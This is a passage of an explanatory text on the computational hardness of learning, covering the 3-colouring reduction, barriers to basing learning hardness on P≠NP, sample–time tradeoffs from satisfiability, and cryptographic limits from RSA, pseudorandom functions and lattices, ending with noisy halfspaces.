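The proof is a reduction that converts any instance of an NP-hard problem, here graph 3-colouring, into a learning task. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with edges joining some pairs of them. A 3-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Pitt and Valiant use a more general colouring problem, which also covers the two-term case. Juba and Lu give the version for graphs in their lecture notes, *CSE 513T Theory of Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning* (2015).

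The reduction assigns a yes/no fact to each vertex, so a graph with n vertices has facts x1 to xn. Each vertex also produces a yes-example, in which its own fact is false and all the others are true. Each edge produces a no-example, in which the facts for its two ends are false and all the others are true. A triangle has three vertices and three edges, so it produces six examples (1 means true and 0 means false):

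| Source | x1 | x2 | x3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Vertex 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| Vertex 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Edge 1–2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Edge 1–3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Edge 2–3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

Colour vertex 1 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue. Then write one term for each colour, listing the facts of all the vertices that do not have that colour. The red term is (x2 AND x3), the green term is (x1 AND x3) and the blue term is (x1 AND x2), which gives the formula

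(x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x2)

This formula is true when at least two of the three facts are true, so it fits all six examples. The same construction works for any graph with a 3-colouring. In the yes-example for a red vertex, the red term leaves out the only false fact, so the term is true. In the no-example for an edge, two facts are false. Because the two ends of the edge have different colours, every term contains at least one of them and is false.

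The reduction also has to work in the other direction, because the learner may return a different formula from this one. Take any OR of three terms that fits all the examples, and call the terms red, green and blue. Each yes-example makes at least one term true, so give its vertex the colour of such a term. Suppose an edge joins vertices i and j and both are red. The red term is true in the example for i, where xi is false, and in the example for j, where xi is true, so it contains neither xi nor its negation. The no-example for the edge differs from the yes-example for j only in xi, so the red term is true there too. The formula then gives yes on a no-example, which contradicts the assumption that it fits, so the colouring must be valid.

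A graph with four vertices and an edge between every pair has no 3-colouring. It produces four yes-examples and six no-examples, and no OR of three terms fits all ten. With only three terms for four yes-examples, some term must be true in two of them. By the same argument, that term is also true in the no-example for the edge between the two corresponding vertices.

To use a learner to test whether a graph is 3-colourable, make all N examples equally likely and set ε below 1/N. For the triangle, ε = 0.1 is small enough, because a formula that gets even one of the six examples wrong has an average error of at least 1/6. If a colouring exists, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner returns a formula that fits every example, and a colouring can be read from that formula. If no colouring exists, the PAC guarantee doesn't apply, because no target in the class could have produced the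 labels. The learner then either exceeds its time limit or returns a formula that gets an example wrong, which a quick check detects. With δ = 1/2, the test never accepts a graph that can't be coloured and accepts one that can at least half the time. An efficient proper learner would therefore put 3-colouring in RP and, since 3-colouring is NP-hard, make RP equal to NP.

The reduction relies on the learner having to succeed under every distribution. It puts all the probability on a few chosen inputs, so a hypothesis with small enough average error must classify all of them correctly. Pitt and Valiant point out that their proofs don't exclude efficient learning under more natural distributions.

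### The same rule in a different form

Pitt and Valiant also show that the class becomes easy to learn if the learner may answer with a different kind of formula. The distributive law turns an OR of ANDs into an AND of ORs. For example, (a AND b) OR c OR d is equivalent to (a OR c OR d) AND (b OR c OR d). In general, an OR of three terms becomes an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of one literal from each term. The triangle formula becomes

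(x1 OR x2) AND (x1 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x3)

once redundant clauses are gone. It is still true exactly when at least two of the facts are true.

The learner can now treat every possible three-literal clause as a new yes/no fact and run the deleting algorithm on these. Twenty facts form 1,140 groups of three, and there are eight ways to negate the members of each group, for a total of 9,120 clauses. Shorter clauses aren't needed, because each is equivalent to an AND of several three-literal ones. The learner starts with all 9,120 clauses and deletes each one that is false in at least one yes-example. This is an improper learner, because most ANDs of clauses are not equivalent to any OR of three terms.

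This method needs a larger sample because there are up to 2^9,120 possible hypotheses. The finite-class bound rises from 7,053 examples to about 633,000, or 90 times as many. The computation takes at most about 5.8 billion checks of a clause against an example, or a few seconds at a billion checks a second. As the number of facts n grows, the bound for the original class grows in proportion to n and the bound for the clauses in proportion to n³. Servedio notes that a learner for every AND of three-literal clauses needs about n³ examples, but nobody has proved that a learner for ORs of three terms does. A faster method with a smaller sample may exist, although this one still has the best known running time after four decades.

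Slightly relaxing the form of the answer may not make learning easier. For any k of at least 4, Pitt and Valiant show that ORs of k terms remain hard to learn even if the learner may use up to 2k − 3 terms. For example, a pharmacist's list of ten reasons is hard to learn even if the learner may answer with a list of seventeen. They also prove that rules such as "at least five of these twelve features" are hard to learn if the learner must answer with a rule of that type. If the learner may give the features unequal weights, the answer can be any halfspace, and halfspaces are efficiently learnable when every label is correct, though not necessarily when some labels are wrong.

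If someone only wants accurate predictions, the hardness of proper learning is therefore weak evidence that a task is infeasible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about neural networks. Fitting a small network of threshold units to data can be NP-hard in the worst case, but a learner can have low error on new data without reproducing the representation that generated the labels. The form of a rule matters more when people have to inspect it. A pharmacy that wants three stated reasons for each decision to ring needs a proper learner, because it would have little use for an AND of several thousand clauses.

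### Whether P ≠ NP can rule out every learner

A stronger hardness result would also cover improper learners. Pitt and Valiant observe that most reasonable classes would be learnable if P equaled NP, because finding a rule that fits the data would then be easy whenever checking one is easy. Any proof that such a class is hard to learn must therefore assume at least P ≠ NP. The cryptographic results that cover every kind of learner rely on stronger assumptions, and researchers would like to know whether P ≠ NP alone is enough.

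The colouring reduction cannot settle whether learning is still NP-hard when the learner may output any small circuit. A graph with n vertices produces at most n + n(n − 1)/2 examples, so the learner can simply return a table of them all. This table makes no errors whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring, so it provides no information about the colouring. To prevent this, the examples must cover far more inputs than a table can hold. But then each input has little probability, and the learner can get many of them wrong while staying within its allowed error.

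The PAC definition creates this difficulty because it combines a worst case over targets with an average over inputs. P ≠ NP concerns only worst-case hardness, so a reduction has to turn hard instances into data on which any efficient learner will make many mistakes, even though the learner may choose where to make them.

Applebaum, Barak and Xiao (2008), in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions*, show that standard kinds of reduction are unlikely to succeed. A reduction must generate its examples efficiently, so it has a program that turns random bits r into an input x and a label y. If someone could start from x and find random bits that produce it, running the program on those bits would give the label of x. This procedure would be an accurate hypothesis, obtained without any learning. It can fail to find the bits for a small share of inputs, because the hypothesis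 only has to be right on average.

The learning task can therefore be hard only if the program is hard to reverse on typical outputs. A function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse in this way is called a one-way function, and much of cryptography depends on such functions. A reduction from an NP-hard problem to learning would come close to deriving cryptography from worst-case hardness, which nobody has managed to do.

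Applebaum and colleagues make this precise for different kinds of reduction. The simplest kind converts each instance of the NP-hard problem into a single learning task, as the colouring proof does. A more general kind sets several tasks in advance and uses the resulting hypotheses only by evaluating them on inputs. If a reduction of either kind showed that learning small circuits is NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems, beginning with P and NP, in which each class contains the one before. Most researchers believe that it never stops growing. A reduction that sets tasks in a fixed number of rounds, using earlier hypotheses to choose later tasks, would instead turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function, which would be a major advance in cryptography.

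The barrier applies to methods of proof and leaves open whether P ≠ NP implies that learning is hard. If one-way functions exist, learning small circuits is hard, so the implication holds trivially. Applebaum and colleagues could not rule out reductions with an unlimited number of rounds.

Progress since then has mostly come from letting the learner use a wider, but still restricted, range of hypotheses. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, study monotone formulas, which use AND and OR but not NOT. They assume the randomized exponential time hypothesis, which holds that even a randomized algorithm needs exponential time to solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes it true. Under this assumption, learning monotone formulas of size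 n takes more than polynomial time, even if the learner may answer with monotone circuits whose size exceeds every polynomial in n. In July 2026 they described a worst-case hardness result for improper learners of these formulas as "beyond reach at this point in time".

### A class built from satisfiability problems

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, obtained a result for improper learners by limiting the number of examples as well as the computing time. They build a class of rules from satisfiability problems, with one target rule for each formula φ over n variables:

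1. If φ is satisfiable, take the first satisfying assignment in dictionary order and write it as a string of n bits.
2. Encode the string with an error-correcting code. This produces a longer string of cn bits, for some constant c, from which a decoder can recover the original even if a small fixed fraction of the bits are wrong.
3. An input to the rule is a pair (ψ, i), where ψ is a formula and i is a position in the encoded string. If ψ is φ itself, the rule outputs the bit at position i, with 1 meaning yes. For every other formula it outputs no.
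4. If φ is unsatisfiable, the rule always outputs no.

For example, let φ be "(a OR b) AND NOT a". Its only satisfying assignment makes a false and b true, which is the string 01. A toy code that repeats every bit three times turns this into 000111. The rule for φ then outputs no on (φ, 1), yes on (φ, 4), and no on any pair that contains a different formula.

The VC dimension of this class is 1. A single input can receive either label, provided that its bit in the encoded string is a 1. But the class cannot shatter two inputs, which would mean labelling them in all four possible ways. If the inputs contain different formulas, no rule accepts both, because each rule accepts only inputs that contain its own formula. If they contain the same formula φ, every rule except the one for φ rejects both, so the rules produce at most two of the four labellings.

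With unlimited time, a learner therefore needs only a few examples. Each yes-example contains φ, so the learner can try all 2^n assignments, find the first one that satisfies φ and reconstruct the rule exactly. If it gets no yes-examples, it outputs the rule that labels everything no, which is accurate enough when yes-examples are rarer than ε. With ε and δ at 1 per cent, 461 examples are enough for any n.

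There is also a fast learner, which memorizes: it labels an input yes only if it has seen that input with the label yes. Each rule labels at most cn inputs yes, so for a given target this learner can output at most 2^(cn) hypotheses. The finite-class bound then gives a sample size of order n. For formulas with 1,000 variables and a code that doubles the length, this comes to 139,090 examples. The slow learner needs only 461 examples, but it may have to try 2^1,000 assignments, or about 10^301.

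| Learner | Examples needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every assignment | A constant number for given ε and δ | Exponential in n |
| Memorizes yes-examples | Order n | Polynomial in n |

Blanc and colleagues prove that if RP ≠ NP, no polynomial-time learner for this class, even an improper one, can reach a certain fixed average error using on the order of log n examples.

The proof turns a fast learner that needs few examples into a fast test of whether a formula φ is satisfiable. If the learner needs m examples, the test picks m random positions in φ's encoded string. The bits there are unknown, but there are only 2^m ways to fill them in, so the test tries them all. For each guess, it gives the learner the guessed labels, evaluates the learner's hypothesis at all cn positions, decodes the result, and checks whether the decoded assignment satisfies φ.

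If φ is satisfiable, one of the guesses is correct. On that guess the learner will probably return a hypothesis that is correct in most positions, and the decoder corrects the rest. If φ is unsatisfiable, no assignment can pass the check, so the test never accepts. Twenty examples give about a million guesses, and when the number of examples m is of order log n, the number of guesses is polynomial in n. The test then runs in polynomial time, which puts satisfiability in RP. The error-correcting code makes it possible to recover an assignment that is correct in every bit from a hypothesis that is only accurate on average.

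The gap is even wider under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, where any learner with at most a certain constant fraction of n examples needs exponential time, while a larger multiple of n allows polynomial time. Blanc and colleagues also construct a related class that shows a trade-off even when every input is equally likely, so the effect doesn't depend on a contrived distribution.

### An equivalence, and the way round the barrier

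This result, together with an earlier observation by Pitt and Valiant, links learning to whether RP equals NP. A class is NP-enumerable if an efficient program could list its rules as small circuits, given a device that instantly answers any question in NP. Most classes researchers study are NP-enumerable.

- If RP = NP, every NP-enumerable class is learnable in polynomial time with a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension.
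- If RP ≠ NP, some NP-enumerable class is not learnable in polynomial time with any number of examples that depends only on its VC dimension (for a fixed ε and δ).

The satisfiability class proves the second statement. Its VC dimension is always 1, so a sample size that depends only on the VC dimension stays constant as n grows, and log n eventually exceeds any constant.

The 2008 barrier does not apply to this reduction, even though the reduction sets all its learning tasks in advance and only evaluates the hypotheses. The barrier concerns learners that may draw as many examples as they like within polynomial time, whereas this reduction needs a small sample. Most of the labels it guesses do not come from any rule in the class. Only one guess has to match a true rule on m examples, but this is likely only when m is small. With a sample of order n, the number of guesses would be exponential.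 The proof must fail for samples that large, because the memorizing learner shows that the class is then easy to learn.

### When data are scarce

A project could have enough data by the measure of VC dimension and still have no feasible way to learn the rule, while a project with far more data could learn it with a simple method. This matters most for rare and dangerous situations, such as landing an aircraft with a dead engine, where each additional example is expensive or risky to collect.

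Both learners need more examples when the accuracy requirement is stricter. For the class with 1,000 variables, lowering ε to the aviation figure of 10^−9 raises the number of examples needed to about 4.6 billion for the slow learner and about 1.4 trillion for the memorizing learner.

The satisfiability class is artificial, however, and the theorem doesn't show that a particular medical or aviation task behaves the same way. Blanc and colleagues suggest looking for similar proofs for more natural classes, such as decision lists (sequences of if-then rules), where researchers have long suspected a trade-off. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) is a survey that discusses both the barrier and the trade-off. It explains that machine learning can succeed in practice despite hardness results because practical methods exploit regularities in natural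 data, whereas the theorems concern guarantees over broad families of targets and distributions.

A designer who cannot get more data can use more computation or look for a justified assumption that narrows the class. A richer kind of hypothesis may make the computation easier, but it can also require more examples, as it did for the pharmacist's three reasons. Judging a fast method by how well it fits a small sample is also risky. Given only 461 examples, all about the target's own formula, the memorizing learner would fit every one. With 2,000 positions and half the bits equal to 1, it would still be wrong on about 40 per cent of new inputs of the same kind. Separate test data would reveal the problem, but it would have to come from the same small supply of examples.

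## Learning to decrypt RSA messages

The satisfiability class became easy to learn once the learner had enough data. Some other rules seem to stay hard no matter how many examples the learner collects or what form its hypothesis takes. Cryptographers create such rules on purpose, because a code is useless if an observer can learn to read it. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant (1994) proved that if certain public-key cryptosystems are secure, there are fairly simple rules that no efficient learner can predict noticeably better than by guessing.

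### An eavesdropper with unlimited examples

Public-key encryption lets anyone send Alice a private message without meeting her first. Alice publishes a procedure for encrypting and keeps a secret, the trapdoor, that makes the procedure easy to reverse. Bob encrypts his message and sends her the result, the ciphertext. Eve, who is listening, knows the ciphertext and the procedure but not the trapdoor.

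RSA is the best-known system of this kind. In a simple version that Servedio presents, Alice chooses two large primes p and q, each of which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and publishes their product N. Bob encrypts a number x by cubing it and keeping only the remainder after division by N. Alice decrypts by raising the ciphertext to the power

d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1) / 3

and again keeping only the remainder.

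If p = 5 and q = 11, then N = 55 and d = (2 × 4 × 10 + 1)/3 = 27. To send the message 7, Bob computes 7^3 = 343, which is 6 × 55 + 13, and sends 13. Alice computes 13^27, divides by 55, and gets a remainder of 7. This works because cubing x and then raising the result to the 27th power gives x^81, and x^40 leaves a remainder of 1 for every x that shares no factor with 55. Therefore x^81, which is x^40 × x^40 × x, leaves the same remainder as x.

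Eve could calculate the 27 if she knew that 55 is 5 × 11. With large primes she has no known efficient way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, but she can try to learn decryption from examples. She picks messages of her own, encrypts them and records each pair backwards, with the ciphertext as the input. PAC learning deals with yes/no rules, so let the label be whether the message is odd:

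| Message Eve picks | Ciphertext (the input) | Is the message odd? (the label) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | no |
| 3 | 27 | yes |
| 4 | 9 | no |
| 6 | 51 | no |
| 8 | 17 | no |
| 9 | 14 | yes |

Eve can make as many examples as she has time for. With an efficient learner, she could turn them into a decryption rule and apply it to Bob's ciphertext.

Eve can recover a whole message if she can find out whether the message behind any given ciphertext is odd. Multiplying the ciphertext for x by 8, which is 2³, produces the ciphertext for 2x. Because N is odd, the remainder of 2x modulo N is even if 2x is less than N and odd if it is more, so Eve learns which half of the range x is in. Each further doubling halves the range again. Starting from the ciphertext 13, Eve asks about 49, 7, 1, 8, 9 and 17. The answers are even, even, odd, even, even and even, so x must be 7.

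That search works only if the predictor is always right. Kearns and Valiant use a harder theorem by Werner Alexi and colleagues, which shows how to recover the message from a predictor that is right only slightly more than half the time. A learner that finds even such a weak hypothesis would therefore break RSA.

A rule with a small average error can usually still fail every time on a few inputs. With RSA, however, decrypting a modest share of the messages for a given N is as hard as decrypting all of them. Suppose a program decrypts only 1 per cent of the ciphertexts for some N. Eve multiplies Bob's ciphertext by the cube of a random number r, which turns it into a random ciphertext, and runs the program on that. She checks the answer by cubing it, and if it is right she divides out r to get Bob's message. Whatever the message is, this takes about a hundred attempts on average, with a new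 r each time. In the small example, r = 2 turns 13 into 49, which decrypts to 14, and half of 14 is 7.

### Why more data doesn't help

Kearns and Valiant's class contains one rule for each choice of primes and public exponent (3 in the version above). Every input includes N and the exponent. The VC dimension is 1, for the same reason as in the satisfiability class. A learner with unlimited time needs only one example, because it can read off N, factor it and calculate d.

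Extra examples are of little use to a fast learner. Memorizing worked on the satisfiability class because each rule had a short list of yes-inputs, but here the list has about 10^616 entries if N has 2,048 bits, a common size in practice.

Kearns and Valiant nevertheless regard the learning problem as fair, because a small circuit for the rule exists and Alice uses it. They contrast it with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob share a long table of random bits and use each bit to hide one bit of a message. Eve can't decrypt those messages either, but there is no short rule for her to learn.

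### Putting the squares in the input

Raising a number to a large power normally takes a long series of squarings, each of which uses the result of the one before. For a 2,048-bit N, it takes about two thousand squarings. A circuit that does this is deep, meaning that the longest chain of gates between an input and the output is long. Kearns and Valiant wanted to show that much shallower circuits are hard to learn too.

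They did this by adding the squares to the input. For the ciphertext 13, the input becomes the list 13, 4, 16, 36, 31, the remainders of 13 raised to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, Alice multiplies 31, 36, 4 and 13 to get 58,032, which leaves a remainder of 7. Eve can compute the same list from the ciphertext, so it gives her no new information. Only the choice of entries to multiply is secret. Servedio quotes the computer scientist Dana Angluin, who described the repeated squaring as "computationally onerous but cryptographically irrelevant".

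A circuit can multiply the chosen entries in depth proportional to log n. If each gate has two inputs and the depth is c × log₂ n, the circuit expands into a formula with at most n^c leaves, because each level at most doubles the number of branches. Boolean formulas of polynomial size can therefore decrypt RSA, so no efficient learner can predict them if RSA is secure.

The result holds even for formulas that never use NOT and use each input entry only once. A learner's input can contain several copies of a fact and of its negation, so such a formula can compute the same function as one that negates facts or uses them many times.

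Kearns and Valiant extend the result to two other classes, deterministic finite automata and constant-depth threshold circuits. A deterministic finite automaton reads its input one symbol at a time and can be in only a limited number of states. A threshold circuit is made of gates that output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Kearns and Valiant describe constant-depth threshold circuits as a kind of simplified neural network.

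### Functions that look random

Valiant had already noticed in 1984 that cryptography was a source of unlearnable rules. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali had recently developed pseudorandom functions. A family of these has one function for each secret n-bit key, and anyone who has the key can compute its function quickly. No efficient program without the key can tell whether a function was drawn from the family or is truly random, even if the program can choose inputs and see the outputs.

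An efficient learner would make it easy to tell whether an unknown function came from the family or was truly random. Someone could run the learner on the function and test its hypothesis on a few hundred new inputs. The hypothesis would be right about 99 per cent of the time if the function came from the family, whereas any hypothesis about a truly random function would be right only about half the time, because the outputs on new inputs would be coin tosses.

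The limit is again computing time, not data. With 128-bit keys and both ε and δ at 1 per cent, the finite-class bound requires only 9,333 examples, but trying every key at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

Pseudorandom functions are hard to learn even when all inputs are equally likely and the learner can make membership queries, meaning it can choose an input and ask for its label. The original argument covers polynomial-size circuits in general, a richer class than formulas. Servedio describes later work in which Moni Naor and Omer Reingold, assuming that certain numbers are hard to factor, found pseudorandom functions in circuits only five layers deep whose gates output the majority value of their inputs.

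Queries do help with some classes. Angluin had shown that a learner can identify finite automata efficiently if it can make queries, whereas the RSA argument rules this out for a learner that only receives random examples. But in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Angluin and Kharitonov show that, under assumptions similar to those of Kearns and Valiant, queries don't help with Boolean formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits. Since a query lets Eve have a ciphertext of her choice decrypted, their proof uses a cryptosystem designed to stay secure against that kind of attack.

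### A random target is already hard

The hard learning tasks in the colouring proof could be rare, so a designer might reasonably hope never to meet one. The RSA result rests on a stronger assumption, that an efficient attacker has a negligible chance of success when Alice draws her primes at random. Under this assumption, an efficient learner must fail for almost every key, so anyone can quickly create a hard learning task by choosing two large primes at random.

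The target and the message are both random, so this is an average-case result over both. Eve can also sample from the input distribution, whereas some hardness results require data that nobody could generate.

In 1993 Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Kearns and Richard Lipton proved a converse, that cryptography is possible if learning is hard on average. They assumed that some class is hard to learn when the target and the inputs come from distributions that an efficient program can sample. They then defined a function that uses some random bits to choose a target and the rest to choose m inputs, and outputs the inputs with their labels. This function is easy to compute. Reversing it means finding a target that fits all m labels, and for large enough m the finite-class bound guarantees that such a target is probably accurate. Anyone who could reverse the function on typical outputs could therefore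 learn the class. Since the class is hard to learn, the function is hard to reverse, and standard techniques turn it into a full one-way function.

One-way functions also yield pseudorandom functions, so the implication holds in both directions. *On White-Box Learning and Public-Key Encryption* (Liu, Mazor and Pass, 2024) describes the classic results as an equivalence between one-way functions and the average-case hardness of learning polynomial-size circuits. If all such circuits were efficiently learnable on average, secure encryption of the usual kinds would be impossible.

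Public-key encryption seems to need more than a one-way function. Eve, the eavesdropper, has the program that generates the examples, whereas an ordinary learner sees only the examples. Liu and colleagues define a learning problem that models her situation. The learner is given the code of a program that produces labelled examples, along with a promise that some small circuit predicts the labels almost perfectly, and must find a circuit that is right at least two-thirds of the time. They prove that public-key encryption exists exactly when this problem is hard in the worst case over "computationally shallow" instances, meaning those whose shortest description would not get much shorter if there were unlimited time to unpack it. If the learner sees only the program's output, the same problem is hard exactly when one-way functions exist. Nobody knows whether access to the code makes the problem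 fundamentally easier.

### How safe the assumptions are

Someone might find a way to break RSA without factoring N. Kearns and Valiant therefore give another version of their result, in which a message is encrypted by squaring it modulo N, and breaking the code is provably as hard as factoring N. For example, let N = 77 = 7 × 11. Both 3² and 25² leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 77, and 25 − 3 = 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. Anyone who can find such square roots can quickly factor N.

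A large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently, so neither version limits a learner that has one. Such a learner could read N from a single example, factor it, and work out the decryption rule.

RSA may also have newer weaknesses. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that a British official confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid but did not name the algorithms. Outsiders disagree about what it affects. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that anything using RSA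 is affected, while the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects 256-bit elliptic curves instead. Refuting the assumption behind the learning theorem would take an algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with key length, so even a practical attack on today's RSA keys might not refute it.

Other hardness results for learning don't depend on factoring. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice from a set of vectors that generates it seems to be hard, even approximately. It seems to stay hard when that vector is much shorter than any lattice vector not parallel to it. Oded Regev had built public-key cryptosystems on this problem. Klivans and Sherstov showed that these systems' messages can be decrypted by checking whether a set of quadratic inequalities all hold. If the input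 also lists the products of pairs of facts, each quadratic inequality becomes a halfspace.

If the lattice problem is hard, no efficient learner exists for intersections of n^c halfspaces, for any fixed c above zero. An intersection gives yes only when all its halfspaces do. A single halfspace is efficiently learnable when the labels are correct, so a fairly small increase in complexity makes a large difference. Later proofs, which assume that random constraint problems are hard, show the same difficulty with even fewer halfspaces.

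In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, for problems on structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits a particular kind of ring, and only when the ring's degree is extremely large. Klivans and Sherstov assume hardness for lattices in general. An algorithm for a special family doesn't contradict this, just as RSA isn't broken because even numbers are easy to factor. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers was reassuring about the general case. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them.

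The algorithm's running time is also quasi-polynomial, on the order of n raised to a multiple of log n when the number of components is fixed. This grows far more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. According to CIRG, using the algorithm against the smallest standard keys would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

Two other papers from 2026 do concern lattices without special structure. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, attacks "learning with errors", the related problem of recovering a linear rule from slightly wrong values. The algorithm's running time is 2 to the power of a constant times n/ln ln n. Since ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million, the improvement is small and the problem remains far from efficiently solvable.

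*A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) would be a more serious threat to the lattice-based result, because its method would solve general lattice problems efficiently on a quantum computer. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a no-go theorem and know of no repair that avoids the theorem's conclusion. Simon revised the paper in October, but they have not withdrawn their theorem. If the algorithm did work, the lattice-based result would no longer limit learners with quantum computers, though it could still limit those with ordinary ones.

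In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a well-known assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, by finding a subexponential algorithm for satisfiability. Cavalar and colleagues had assumed the randomized form of this hypothesis in their hardness result for monotone formulas, and Blanc and colleagues had assumed it for the wider of their two gaps, so those results are no longer supported. The main theorem of Blanc and colleagues assumes only RP ≠ NP and is unaffected, as are the RSA and lattice results. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

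### Networks that learn anyway

If RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn simplified neural networks. Yet trained neural networks recognize speech and read X-rays every day, which someone might take as evidence that the theorem is irrelevant or that its assumption is wrong.

But the theorem, like the earlier hardness results, rules out only learners that succeed on every rule in the class. A class is hard if it contains one hard family, even if it also contains many easy rules, such as AND-formulas. We have no particular reason to expect the rule that separates a healthy lung from a diseased one to involve decryption, so a network that learns this rule does not threaten RSA.

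This answers the objection, but it also means that a network's size and design cannot by themselves explain why training works. A developer who wants to prove in advance that training will succeed has to identify the property of the task or the data that makes success possible, and justify assuming it for the system in question. Showing that some setting of the network's parameters would compute the right answer isn't enough, because some setting would also decrypt Alice's messages.

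An otherwise easy task can contain a hard region. Suppose the correct rule is simple on 98 per cent of inputs but depends on the last bit of an RSA message on the other 2 per cent. A learner that learns the simple part and guesses on the rest has an average error of 1 per cent, which satisfies a PAC guarantee with ε = 0.01. The error in the hard region would stay close to 50 per cent even with more of the hard inputs in the training data, since Eve already has as many examples as she wants. Natural hazards are unlikely to have this form, but an opponent could create such a region deliberately.

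### One system of a fixed size

The theorem gives no lower bound for a single N. A short program containing the number 27 decrypts every message when N = 55, and a similar program exists for every other N, even if nobody knows how to find it. This kind of hardness only makes sense for a key drawn at random from a family that keeps growing.

The input size at which learning becomes hard also depends on the construction. If p and q have l bits each, an input in Kearns and Valiant's class takes up to 4l² + 8l + 2 bits. A system with 10,000 yes/no facts therefore has room for primes of only 49 bits, and a laptop can factor their product, a number of about 30 digits, in seconds. A 2,048-bit N requires about 4.2 million bits of input, which would still fit in a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. Rules on much smaller inputs can also be hard to learn. Nobody knows how to learn the rules computed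 by standard ciphers, which take 128-bit inputs but use deeper circuits.

These theorems therefore don't show that a particular network will fail to learn a particular task. They also don't weaken the evidence from independent tests of a finished system, because a bound based on test data holds no matter how the system was produced. They matter more when training fails. The usual response is to collect more examples, but the obstacle may be computation, in which case more data might not reduce the error.

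## A linear rule when a few labels are wrong

Halfspaces are among the simplest rules in machine learning, and an efficient learner can find one that fits the data whenever every label is correct. But a small share of wrong labels can make the task intractable, even though nobody designed halfspaces to be hard to learn from examples, as cryptographers did with RSA.

Suppose the pharmacist uses a points system. Each of the twenty facts adds or subtracts points, and the pharmacist rings if the total exceeds a threshold t. If only facts 1 and 3 are true of a prescription and its label is yes, the points for those facts must satisfy w1 + w3 > t to match the label. A label of no reverses the inequality. Ten thousand prescriptions give ten thousand inequalities in 21 unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, finds a solution in polynomial time if one exists.

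A single wrong label can leave the system of inequalities without a solution, and the learner then has to choose which inequalities to give up. If 100 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, there are about 6.5 × 10^241 sets of 100 to choose from. A program can efficiently minimize the total amount by which the inequalities fail, but this does not always minimize the number that fail, because one mislabelled example far from the boundary can add more to the total than many close to it.

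Exhaustive search works when each example has only a few measurements. With two measurements, a program only needs to try the roughly 50 million lines through pairs of examples, with tiny shifts to either side. With twenty, the same approach has about 4 × 10^61 candidates.

### Coming close to the best rule

Agnostic learning makes no assumption about where the labels come from. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025) give the standard definition in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*. The distribution D now produces pairs (x, y) of an input and a label, and OPT is the lowest error rate that any rule in the class achieves against those labels. For every D, the learner must output, with high probability, a hypothesis h with

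Pr over (x, y) from D [ h(x) ≠ y ] ≤ OPT + ε

The guarantee now holds for any pattern of wrong labels and any distribution of inputs, but the error is still an average over inputs. If the best halfspace disagrees with 1 per cent of the labels and ε is 1 per cent, the learner may disagree with up to 2 per cent.

Learning from noisy labels takes more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough to measure the error of every rule in a finite class H to within ε/2, and the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample is then within ε of the best. For AND-formulas over twenty facts, with ε and δ at 1 per cent, this is about 545,000 prescriptions, compared with 2,658 without noise. Testing all 3.5 billion formulas against them would take 22 days at a billion comparisons a second, so the pharmacy could tolerate noisy labels at this size. The hardness results concern what happens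 as the number of features grows.

### From 99 per cent to 51

Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues prove in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (2006) that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a halfspace that is right on 51 per cent of the examples, even when some halfspace is right on 99 per cent. The same holds if 99 is replaced by any figure below 100 and 51 by any figure above 50. A learner can always reach 50 per cent by drawing any boundary and choosing which side to call yes. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved the result independently, and their version holds even when every feature is yes/no.

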